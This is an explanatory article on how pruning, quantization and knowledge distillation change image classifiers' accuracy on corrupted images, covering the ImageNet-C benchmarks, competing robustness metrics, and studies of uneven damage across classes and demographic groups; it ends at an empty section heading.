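# How pruning, quantization and distillation change image classifiers' robustness to corrupted images

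## How classifiers are compressed and how corruption robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of arithmetic controlled by millions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's labels match those people gave to a large set of example pictures. Compression makes a network smaller or reduces the computation it needs. Pruning removes weights, quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, and distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Engineers usually judge a compressed network by its clean accuracy, the share of uncorrupted test images it classifies correctly, which compression often reduces very little. Corrupted accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after noise, blur, fog or a similar defect has degraded the images.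 Compression can lower one of these accuracies without lowering the other.

The gap matters most on "edge" devices such as phones, drones, robots and cars, which have little memory and power and run the network on board instead of sending pictures to a data centre. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, reported that on an older 45-nanometre chip, fetching one 32-bit number from off-chip memory took 640 picojoules, compared with 5 from the small on-chip memory. A network with a billion connections, running 20 times a second, would use 12.8 watts for off-chip fetches alone, far more than a typical mobile device can supply. These devices also take degraded pictures. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, list the usual causes as sensor noise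 in low light, blur from movement or poor focus, JPEG compression, rain and snow. A compressed network on a drone therefore has to classify degraded images, and testing it only on clean photographs doesn't measure how well it does so.

### Pruning

The basic pruning method, set out by Han and colleagues, is to train the network normally, remove every connection whose weight is smaller in absolute value than some threshold, and then retrain the network so that the remaining weights can compensate for the missing ones. Removing a weight near zero barely changes the layer's output, because the weight multiplies its input by almost nothing. This magnitude criterion is only a heuristic, since a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a tiny one. Some methods therefore multiply each weight by the typical size of its input before ranking the weights.

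Code usually implements pruning with a mask $c$, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. The pruned network runs with the weights $c \odot \theta$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For example, if the weights are 0.8, −0.03, 0.4 and 0.01, and pruning removes those with absolute value below 0.05, the mask is 1, 0, 1, 0 and the sparsity (the fraction of weights at zero) is 50%. In the basic recipe, the mask still applies during retraining, so the removed weights remain at zero while the others change.

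Pruned networks keep their accuracy largely because they are retrained. Han and colleagues pruned AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy began to fall when about a third of the weights were left without retraining, but only at about a tenth with it. Repeating the cycle of pruning and retraining increased the reduction from 5-fold to 9-fold. The final network had 6.7 million weights instead of 61 million, and its error rate was 42.77%, compared with 42.78% for the original. These results measure accuracy only on clean images. Retraining on clean photographs does not directly train the remaining weights to preserve whatever had helped the network classify foggy ones.

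Unstructured pruning removes individual weights. Structured pruning removes whole filters (a filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image to detect one pattern), channels or neurons, often ranking filters by the sum of their absolute weights. Removing half of a layer's filters leaves an ordinary layer of half the size, which runs faster on any chip. Unstructured pruning instead sets the removed weights to zero and keeps the layer's shape, so it saves time only where the chip or software library can skip the zeros. Ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) note in *Lost in Pruning* that unstructured pruning brings little speed-up compared with structured pruning.

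Pruning reduces storage more easily than computation. A sparse network has to record the positions of its remaining weights, but Han and colleagues put that overhead at only 15.6%. The number of arithmetic operations can fall much less than the number of weights. Pruning removed eight-ninths of AlexNet's weights but only about two-thirds of its computation, because most of the weights were in the final, fully connected layers, while the convolutional layers (which apply filters) did most of the arithmetic and tolerated less pruning.

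### Quantization

Networks usually train with 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point numbers. Storing them as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the cost of matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, according to Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*. The common scheme is uniform quantization, which moves each number to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. For $b$ bits and a grid centred on zero,

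$$x_q = \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\mathrm{round}\!\left(\tfrac{x}{s}\right),\, -2^{b-1},\, 2^{b-1}-1\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,x_q .$$

Here $x$ is the original number, $s$ is the scale (the spacing of the grid), and $x_q$ is the integer that the device stores. Eight bits allow integers from −128 to 127, and four bits allow −8 to 7. The clamp replaces any integer outside the range with the nearest one inside it. De-quantization multiplies $x_q$ by $s$ to give $\hat{x}$, the approximation that the network in effect computes with.

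Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, and one of them is 0.35.

- With 8 bits, set $s = 1/127$. Then $0.35/s = 44.45$, which rounds to 44, and $44/127 = 0.3465$. The error is 0.0035.
- With 4 bits, set $s = 1/7$. Then $0.35/s = 2.45$, which rounds to 2, and $2/7 = 0.2857$. The error is 0.064, eighteen times as large.

Rounding error can never exceed half a grid step, $s/2$. Clipping error has no such limit, as *OneComp* (2026), a paper on compressing generative models, also points out. If the same layer contains an outlier of 1.6, both grids clamp it to 1.0, and extra bits don't reduce the error of 0.6. Increasing the 4-bit scale to $1.6/7$ brings 1.6 inside the range, but the weight of 0.35 then becomes 0.457, an error of 0.107 instead of 0.064. Every choice of scale trades clipping error against rounding error, and the tradeoff is much harder with 4 bits because the grid has far fewer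 levels.

Many uses need a lopsided grid, because the values in question are never negative. The general version of the formula adds an integer offset, the zero-point $z$:

$$x_q = \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\mathrm{round}\!\left(\tfrac{x}{s}\right)+z,\; 0,\; 2^{b}-1\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(x_q - z).$$

Because $z$ is an integer, zero itself survives without error, which is useful in networks that pad image borders with zeros.

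Most deployments also quantize the activations, the intermediate values that flow between layers. Unlike the range of the weights, which can be read directly from the network, the range of the activations depends on the input images. Post-training quantization (PTQ), which lowers precision after training with little or no further training, estimates that range from a small sample of images called the calibration set. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization*, observe that such methods often assume that calibration and test images come from the same distribution. Noise or fog in the test images breaks this assumption. Activations might then fall outside the grid and be clipped, or bunch up in a small part of it, where a given rounding error does more damage. Experiments are needed to show whether either happens often enough to matter.

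The alternative to post-training quantization (PTQ) is quantization-aware training (QAT), which simulates the rounding while the network trains or fine-tunes. Nagel and colleagues report that PTQ is usually enough for 8 bits with accuracy close to the floating-point original, while QAT needs labelled data and more training but makes lower precision workable.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, on targets supplied by a large trained network, the teacher. It changes how the student learns without changing its arithmetic. Most experiments use a form that goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The paper points out that the probabilities a trained classifier assigns to wrong classes carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is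 still much higher than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot. An ordinary label such as "car" omits this information.

The trouble is that those small probabilities are too small to influence training, so Hinton and colleagues inflate them. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)} .$$

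The temperature $T$ is normally 1. If the logits are 10 for car, 6 for truck and 1 for carrot, the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.01% at $T = 1$, and roughly 68%, 25% and 7% at $T = 4$. The probabilities at $T = 4$ give a student trained to match them a stronger signal about which classes resemble each other.

The training loss then combines the true label with the teacher's softened output:

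$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q) + (1-\alpha)\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(T)} \,\big\|\, q^{(T)}\right).$$

The first term, cross-entropy, is small when the student gives high probability $q$ to the correct label $y$ at temperature 1. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that reaches zero when the student's softened probabilities $q^{(T)}$ equal the teacher's $p^{(T)}$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with considerably less weight on the labels than on the teacher, and recent work still uses this weighting. *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026), which studies networks that grade eye disease, uses $\alpha = 0.3$ in its main experiments. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients of the softened term, which shrink in proportion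 to $1/T^2$. Without it, raising the temperature would reduce the teacher's influence relative to that of the labels. (The 2015 version used cross-entropy for the second term too, which differs only by a constant that depends on the teacher, so the student trains the same way.) After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

In an early distillation experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on images randomly shifted by up to two pixels. It made 67 test errors, while a smaller network trained normally made 146. The same small network made 74 when trained to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20, although its own training images were not shifted. The researchers took this as evidence that the student had picked up some of the teacher's tolerance to shifts. If so, a student might also pick up a teacher's robustness to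 noise. The experiment is only suggestive, because the normally trained small network had no regularization (nothing to stop it memorising its training set), and softened targets could have helped simply by reducing memorisation.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also covers later methods that go beyond final outputs and train the student to match the teacher's intermediate layers, or the similarities the teacher computes between examples.

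### The corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard tests in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used algorithms to apply 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity, and released the resulting 75 versions of the set as ImageNet-C.

| Group | Corruptions | Typical cause |
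|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | Lighting, local stretching, upsampling, lossy compression |

The severities range from barely visible to ruinous. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask that networks not be trained on the fifteen corruptions, because a model fitted to them could score well without coping any better with others. They supply four more (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning and validation, and they allow training with other distortions and with standard augmentation such as cropping and mirroring. They saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture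 in the Gaussian-noise set also carries a trace of JPEG compression.

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same idea to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in 10 and 100 classes, with 10,000 test images each. They take little compute to run, and much of the compression literature relies on them. Wang and colleagues count 19 corruption types in the CIFAR versions, including the four extra ones, while other researchers average over the main 15, so two "CIFAR-10-C accuracies" may not cover the same images. A more serious problem is that results on corrupted 32-by-32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones, according to Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of their paper. No version of the benchmark covers every condition found in outdoor photographs. Wang and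 colleagues describe several newer sets that try to cover some of what is missing, including one that uses the three-dimensional layout of the scene to render fog and blur more realistically.

Common corruptions are a different thing from adversarial perturbations, small changes that an attacker computes for one particular classifier to make it fail. With $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its label, Hendrycks and Dietterich write the two kinds of robustness as

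$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y).$$

The left side is an average over a set $C$ of corruptions chosen independently of the classifier, while the right side is the worst case over all perturbations $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other, and compression can improve one while worsening the other. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier ImageNet study in which networks quantized to fewer bits resisted adversarial attacks better and natural corruptions worse.

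### Four ways to score the damage

Corrupted accuracy is the plainest measure: the share of corrupted images that the network classifies correctly, averaged over corruptions and normally over all five severities. Its weakness is that some corruptions are much harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference model. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$,

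$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of $\mathrm{CE}_c$ over the corruptions, expressed as a percentage. Lower is better, and the reference model itself scores 100.

An mCE is close to useless without a named reference network. The original benchmark uses AlexNet, but some compression papers, including Da Silva and colleagues', use the uncompressed version of the network under test. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7 for an uncompressed ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, meaning that it makes about 23% fewer errors on corrupted images than AlexNet does. Da Silva and colleagues happen to report the same figure for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C after pruning, weight clustering and quantization. Their result is far more surprising, because it means the compressed network makes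 about 23% fewer errors than its own uncompressed original.

A second problem is that mCE mixes robustness with clean accuracy, so a network that gets worse on all images also gets a worse mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define relative mCE, which counts only the errors that corruption adds to a model's clean error, again divided by the same quantity for AlexNet. ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0, which means that corruption adds slightly more to its error than to AlexNet's, even though its total error on corrupted images is well below AlexNet's.

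The 2018 paper includes an early test of a pruned network that has this problem. It reports a clean error of 26.3% and an mCE of 80.8, relative to AlexNet, for CondenseNet, a compact design with pruned filters, and judges it slightly less robust than larger models of similar accuracy. That seems right compared with DenseNet-121 (25.6% clean error, mCE 73.4), but not compared with VGG-19 with batch normalization, an older and much larger network (25.8%, mCE 81.6). The comparison is weak evidence about pruning itself because the designs differ in too many other ways. A fair test compares the compressed network with its own dense model, the uncompressed network it came from, and measures whether compression loses more accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones.

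Researchers have two main ways of putting that question. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, use what can be called the relative drop: the compressed model's loss of corrupted accuracy as a percentage of the dense model's corrupted accuracy. Liebenwein and colleagues use the difference in excess error. A model's excess error is its error on corrupted images minus its error on clean ones, and the measure subtracts the dense model's excess error from the compressed model's. It comes to the same thing as the percentage points lost on corrupted images beyond those lost on clean images. Zero means that clean accuracy gave fair warning. (They computed it at severity 3 only, and they also define a "prune potential", the highest sparsity a network can bear before its error rises by more than a set margin.)

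These measures can give different results for the same pair of models. For example, a hypothetical dense network might have 76% clean accuracy and 40% accuracy under one corruption, while its compressed version has 72% and 36%.

| Measure | Clean images | Corrupted images | Harm looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 4 | 4 | Proportionate |
| Loss as a share of the dense model's accuracy | 5.3% | 10.0% | Worse on corrupted images |
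| Growth in the error rate | 16.7% | 6.7% | Worse on clean images |

The difference in excess error is zero, so by that measure compression has not reduced robustness. The relative drop in accuracy on corrupted images is 10%, nearly double the drop on clean images, which suggests that it has. The mCE with the dense model as reference is 106.7, a 6.7% increase in error on corrupted images. Clean error grew by 16.7%, so one could argue from the mCE that the compressed model is relatively robust. All three calculations are correct, but the last two rows support opposite conclusions. With the clean accuracies fixed at 76% and 72%, this happens for any corrupted accuracy of the compressed model between 30% and about 37.9%.

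The relative drop is the most sensitive of these measures when the dense model's accuracy is already low. A fall from 10% to 8% is a 20% relative drop but only two percentage points. The difference in excess error is too insensitive in such cases. A model that classifies only 5% of heavily corrupted images correctly can lose at most five more points, so compression can eliminate its remaining accuracy and barely change the measure. Readers can calculate all of these measures if a paper reports raw clean and corrupted accuracies for both models. If it reports only one derived measure, the choice of measure affects how the result looks.

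## Gradual magnitude pruning of ResNet-50 on ImageNet

Much of the concern about compressed classifiers goes back to a 2019 paper by Hooker, Courville and colleagues, first posted as *Selective Brain Damage* and later retitled *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They pruned ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found that clean accuracy fell modestly, while performance on some classes, images and corruptions fell much more. The first version covered only pruning, and the later one added quantization. The paper reports accuracies for dense and pruned networks under each corruption, so we can also use it to compare the relative drop, the difference in excess error and the mCE on real data.

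### Pruning during training

Han and colleagues trained a network, pruned it and then retrained it. Gradual magnitude pruning does all of this in a single training run, removing the smallest weights a few at a time while the network is still learning. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, set out the version that Hooker and colleagues use. At regular intervals the code sorts the weights in each layer by absolute value and masks the smallest until the layer reaches a scheduled sparsity,

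$$s(p) = s_{\text{final}}\left[1 - (1 - p)^3\right].$$

Here $s_{\text{final}}$ is the target sparsity, and $p$ is the fraction of the pruning period that has passed. The formula assumes, as is usual, that no weights have been pruned at the start. The third power makes pruning fast at first, when many weights are redundant, and slow near the end, when few are.

Hooker and colleagues pruned every 500 steps between steps 1,000 and 9,000 of a 32,000-step run. For a target sparsity of 90%, the formula gives 52% at step 3,000, 79% at step 5,000 and 89% at step 7,000. The network then trains at its final sparsity for the last 23,000 steps, almost three-quarters of the run. Networks need this time to recover. When Zhu and Gupta pruned InceptionV3, another ImageNet network, to 87.5% sparsity, it suffered a near-catastrophic loss of accuracy partway through pruning and regained most of it almost as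 quickly. It finished at 74.6% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for the dense version.

Zhu and Gupta stop updating a weight while the mask covers it, but Hooker and colleagues keep updating it, so a weight pruned by mistake can grow and return to the network.

Two unpruned networks that start from different random weights disagree on some images, so comparing one unpruned network with one pruned network would mix this variation with the effect of pruning. Hooker and colleagues therefore trained 30 networks at each of six sparsities, with 0, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the weights removed. Clean accuracy averaged 76.68% for the unpruned networks, 75.02% at 70% sparsity and 72.60% at 90% sparsity.

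### Which classes lose accuracy

If pruning affected all classes equally, each class would lose as many points as the average. Hooker and colleagues test this one class at a time. With $\beta_t^c$ for the accuracy on class $c$ at sparsity $t$, and $\beta_t$ for the overall accuracy, the hypothesis of an equal effect is

$$\beta_0^c - \beta_0 = \beta_t^c - \beta_t .$$

The left side has one value per dense network, and the right side has one per pruned network. Welch's t-test compares the means of the two samples without assuming equal variances. It flags the class if a difference that large would arise by chance at most 5% of the time.

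The test flagged 372 of the 1,000 classes at 70% sparsity and 637 at 90%, compared with 119 after quantization to fixed-point 8-bit integers. (The first version of the paper has lower counts for pruning, 317 and 582.)

Of the 582 classes flagged in the first version, 337 improved relative to the average and 245 got worse. "Muzzle" had the largest relative loss, falling by 16.9 points while the average fell by 4.1. "CD player" gained 4.7 points, but a class that lost only one point would also count as a relative improvement. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* that some such improvements are inevitable. When every class has the same number of test images, as in ImageNet, the classes' deviations from the average must add up to zero, so if some classes fall faster than the average, others have to fall more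 slowly.

The counts also include false alarms. With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 classes would appear significant even if pruning had no effect, and the paper mentions no correction for this. Chance would produce about as many classes as the 51 reported at 10% sparsity in the first version and the 58 reported for 16-bit floating-point storage in the later version. The 119 for 8-bit quantization is above chance, but perhaps only 70 of those classes reflect a real change. Chance cannot explain the much higher counts at 70% and 90% sparsity, but even those are a poor measure of how large the damage is, because with 30 networks in each group the test can detect very small shifts.

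The effect was much weaker when Hooker and colleagues pruned a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell only from 94.53% to 94.14% at 90% sparsity, and the test flagged two of the ten classes, both of which had improved relative to the average. The researchers suspect this network had far more weights than it needed for the easier task.

### Images on which the networks disagree

Hooker and colleagues also looked for the individual images that pruning affects. For each test image, they compared the most common prediction among the 30 dense networks with the most common prediction among the 30 pruned networks, and called the image a Pruning Identified Exemplar (PIE) if the two differed. The definition doesn't use the true label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

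Of the 50,000 test images, 3,073 were PIEs at 70% sparsity and 5,136 at 90%. But there were also 1,694 at 10% sparsity, which lowered clean accuracy by only 0.02 points, and 2,019 with 16-bit storage. Many PIEs are therefore probably images on which the dense networks were almost evenly split. Suppose 16 of the 30 dense networks label a picture "canoe" and 14 label it "paddle". If two votes switch from "canoe" to "paddle" after pruning, the picture becomes a PIE. A picture that goes from 30 votes for "canoe" to 16 does not, although far more votes have switched. Comparing two separate groups of 30 dense networks would show how many PIEs appear without any compression.

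PIEs are also hard for dense networks, and removing them from the test set raises the accuracy of both dense and pruned networks. To find out why, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers at an industrial research lab to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were PIEs.

| Property | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the picture | 62% | 40% |
| Fine distinction between similar classes | 41% | 7% |
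| Wrong or inadequate label | 22% | 12% |
| Visible corruption | 11% | 13% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 4% | 4% |

Degraded photographs were no more common among PIEs than among other images, although the comparison is rough because the volunteers also counted black-and-white pictures and overlaid text as corruption. The PIE results are therefore not evidence that pruning does particular harm on blurred or noisy images. Many PIEs may not be evidence of harm of any kind, since a changed prediction isn't clearly an error when the label is wrong or when a picture shows both a canoe and a paddle. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021), which proposes other measures of bias in compressed networks, also objects that not every image the method flags represents a problem.

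### The ImageNet-C results

Hooker and colleagues ran the dense and pruned networks on 12 types of corruption from ImageNet-C and averaged the results over the five severities. They did not run the quantized networks on ImageNet-C, so the paper has no evidence on how noise or fog affects 8-bit networks.

The table below covers ten of the corruptions. The first version of the paper reports its results as percentages of each network's clean accuracy. The accuracies shown here are converted from those percentages and could be off by a tenth or two of a percentage point at 70% sparsity. The last four columns are calculated from the accuracies, and the difference in excess error is in percentage points.

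| Corruption | Dense | 70% sparse | 90% sparse | Relative drop at 70% | Relative drop at 90% | Difference in excess error at 70% | Difference in excess error at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% | 10.3% | 40.1% | 2.7 | 12.9 |
| Shot noise | 43.8% | 39.9% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 29.7% | 2.3 | 8.9 |
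| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% | 7.6% | 27.6% | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Pixelate | 57.3% | 54.9% | 51.3% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Fog | 56.2% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 3.2% | 10.4% | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Defocus blur | 49.8% | 47.5% | 44.7% | 4.6% | 10.2% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Contrast | 42.3% | 41.3% | 38.0% | 2.3% | 10.1% | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| JPEG | 65.7% | 63.4% | 60.6% | 3.5% | 7.9% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% | 2.9% | 7.7% | 0.4 | 1.3 |
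| Elastic | 57.1% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 3.6% | 7.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Pruning to 90% sparsity reduces accuracy much more on images with impulse noise than on clean images. Accuracy under impulse noise falls from 42.23% to 25.29%, a loss of 16.94 points and a relative drop of 40.1%. Accuracy on clean images falls by 4.08 points, so the difference in excess error is 12.86 points.

For the contrast corruption, the absolute and relative drops in accuracy lead to different conclusions. Pruning lowers accuracy from 42.30% to 38.04%, a loss of 4.26 points, only 0.18 more than on clean images. But the relative drop is 10.1%, nearly double the clean figure of 5.3%, because accuracy before pruning is about 42% on these images, compared with 77% on clean ones. Similarly, pruning lowers accuracy on glass blur from 40.89% to 36.87%. The loss of 4.02 points is slightly smaller than on clean images, but the relative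 drop is larger, at 9.8%.

Relative drops and percentage-point drops lead to different conclusions throughout the experiment. At 90% sparsity, accuracy falls by a larger fraction on each of the 12 corruptions than on clean images, so pruning appears to harm all of them disproportionately. In percentage points, the extra harm is mostly on the three noise corruptions, and the difference in excess error for the other nine ranges from −0.06 to 1.95 points. At 70% sparsity, the extra loss on noise is only about two or three points, and the network loses less accuracy on contrast than on clean images.

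At 90% sparsity, clean error grows by 17.5%, from 23.3% to 27.4%. Error grows by 29% on impulse noise and by 23% on the other two kinds of noise, but by only about 7% on contrast and glass blur. The mCE over the ten corruptions in the table and glass blur is about 115.5, with the dense networks as the reference, so pruning increases error proportionally slightly less on corrupted images than on clean ones. Over the same 11 corruptions, the average relative drop is 15.6% and the average difference in excess error is 3.4 points. The mCE alone doesn't show the loss of 17 points on impulse noise, and the relative drops alone would wrongly suggest that contrast and glass blur are special problems too.

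The often-cited 40% figure from this experiment is the relative drop in accuracy on impulse noise, not a loss of 40 percentage points. The paper's main text gives it for shot noise (as 40.11%) and its table gives it for impulse noise (as 40.12%), but only impulse noise fits the accuracies. The main text also calls brightness the least affected corruption, though elastic distortion has a slightly smaller relative drop. A more important uncertainty is how many networks these averages cover, since the table's caption gives 50 and the appendix text gives 5. The table also has no margins of error. The loss on noise at 90% sparsity is probably too large to come from random variation between training runs, but differences of a few tenths of a point could.

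### Spare capacity as an explanation

Hooker and colleagues attribute their findings to the network's capacity. In their account, a large network has more weights than it needs for typical pictures, and the surplus helps it with rare or difficult ones. Pruning would then preserve average performance but lower performance on a small part of the data. The weaker effect on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation, since the network there had capacity left over. Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, also found that extra capacity helped against corrupted inputs, but this is weak support for a claim about ResNet-50 because the networks were small and only had to tell two handwritten digits apart.

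The ImageNet-C results fit less well with the explanation that pruning mainly hurts performance on whatever was hardest. Impulse noise, contrast and glass blur are about equally hard for the dense networks, which score between 40.9% and 42.3% on them. The 90%-sparse networks lost about four times as many points on impulse noise as on either of the others, so something about noise besides its difficulty must matter. All three noise corruptions alter individual pixels independently of their neighbours, unlike contrast and blur, but the experiment does not identify which weights deal with such changes or why pruning would remove them.

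*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Fioretto and colleagues, 2022) attributes the uneven damage to differences between groups in the size of their gradients (how strongly their examples push on the weights in training) and in their distance to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. A small change in the network can put an image near the boundary on the wrong side. Noise might move more images close to the boundary than contrast does, but we can't test that with the ImageNet-C accuracies alone.

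The experiment also doesn't show whether pruning itself causes the extra loss, because it doesn't include a dense network with the same clean accuracy as the pruned ones. The 90%-sparse networks reach 72.6% accuracy on clean images, four points below the dense networks. A dense network with that accuracy might do just as badly on impulse noise.

An engineer with limited memory also needs to compare a large pruned network with a small dense one. Zhu and Gupta did this on clean images using MobileNet, a family of compact networks for phones. At 90% sparsity, MobileNet kept 0.46 million weights and classified 61.8% of ImageNet correctly, while a narrower dense MobileNet with the same number of weights classified 50.6% correctly. That gap is wide enough that the pruned network could easily be the better choice on noisy images too, even if pruning had made it much less robust. Neither paper tests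 small dense networks on corrupted images.

### Underrepresented groups

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) then applied the same approach to photographs of people in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. They trained ResNet-18 to decide whether a celebrity in CelebA, a set of labelled face photographs, was blond. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning to 95% sparsity reduced overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. In the table, a false positive is a non-blond person the network labels blond, and a false negative is a blond person it labels non-blond.

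| Error rate | Dense | 95% sparse | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, false positives | 0.93% | 1.39% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Women, false positives | 4.12% | 4.39% | 0.27 | 6% |
| Men, false negatives | 62.65% | 67.92% | 5.27 | 8% |
| Women, false negatives | 19.09% | 26.78% | 7.69 | 40% |
| Men, all errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 0.58 | 24% |
| Women, all errors | 7.15% | 8.92% | 1.77 | 25% |

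The paper emphasizes the false positives, which rose by half for men and by 6% for women. But the increase for men is less than half a percentage point, from a very low starting rate. False negatives rose more for women in both relative and absolute terms. For all errors together, the relative increases are nearly identical, but women's error rate rose by three times as many percentage points. The result for age is more robust, because the error rate rose more in both relative and absolute terms among people whom the dataset does not mark as young (from 5.73% to 7.78%) than among the young (from 5.17% to 6.23%).

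The follow-up renames PIEs as Compression Identified Exemplars and adds a ranking that avoids the problem of narrow majorities. An image's score is the sum of the absolute changes in each label's votes among the 30 networks after compression. The picture that went from 16 votes for "canoe" and 14 for "paddle" to the reverse would score 4, while the one that lost 14 of its 30 "canoe" votes to "paddle" would score 28. Using the original majority rule on clean face images, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues found 3,229 exemplars at 90% sparsity and 555 at 30%, compared with 404 and 414 for two kinds of 8-bit post-training quantization.

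They also report that accuracy on such exemplars is only about 50%. This is not very striking, because the task has two possible answers and the majority prediction flips most easily on images where the networks were already evenly divided. Half the networks are wrong on such an image, whatever its true label is.

### Is the pruning recipe to blame?

Other researchers have found the same kind of uneven damage. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) documents growing imbalances between classes across more than 100,000 pruned image classifiers. *As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the PIE analysis on text, with 30 networks per setting and eight pruning methods. Accuracy again fell much more on PIEs than on the data as a whole, but the PIEs were spread across common and rare classes, so class rarity alone can't explain them.

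Good and colleagues trained 30 networks per setting on small image sets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They found that heavy pruning widened the gap between the classes a network handled well and those it handled badly, while moderate pruning could narrow it. Their measure divides each class's distance from the average by that average, which leads to the same ambiguity as with corruptions. In their example, two classes fall from 90% and 70% to 70% and 50%. Both lose 20 points, so the test that Hooker and colleagues use would show no uneven effect, but each class's distance from the average has grown from an eighth of the average to a sixth.

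The pruning method also seems to matter. Tropeano and colleagues removed 90% of the weights of BERT, a language model. In one task, 16% of the examples were PIEs when the researchers removed the smallest weights in stages and fine-tuned the rest, 35% when they removed the smallest weights before training, and 66% when they removed random weights in stages.

*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) is the most direct challenge to the original method. Hooker and colleagues remove the same fraction of weights from every layer, which can remove too many from a layer that needs most of them. Iofinova and colleagues instead rank all the network's weights together, so sparsity can vary between layers, and they train for longer. Their ResNet-18 networks, which predict all 40 CelebA attributes at once, averaged 91.3% accuracy at 95% sparsity, compared with 90.4% for the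 dense version. Bias did not increase significantly up to 90–95% sparsity, though it did beyond that for some groups.

This is good evidence that very sparse networks need not become more biased. It doesn't show which change made the difference, because Iofinova and colleagues changed both the ranking and the training schedule, and trained their main networks on 40 attributes together instead of one. Joint training matters even without pruning, because their dense networks exaggerated some links between attributes and gender about three times as much when trained on a single attribute. It is also unclear whether the original ImageNet networks trained for long enough. Hooker and colleagues describe 32,000 steps with 1,024 images each as about 90 passes through the training set, but with about 1.28 million training images, that is only about 26 passes.

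*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) supports part of this criticism with much smaller models that detect intrusions from tables of network data. Most of the uneven damage in these models came from pruning every layer to the same degree and was avoidable, but some remained. The paper cautions that this does not overturn the results for large image networks, where the first layer has thousands of weights and the standard pruning code leaves it dense. None of these experiments on bias tests noise or blur, but *A Winning Hand* (2021) raises a similar objection for corrupted images, reporting that some other pruning methods produce sparse networks that are more robust than their dense counterparts.

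## How far networks can be pruned before they fail on corrupted images

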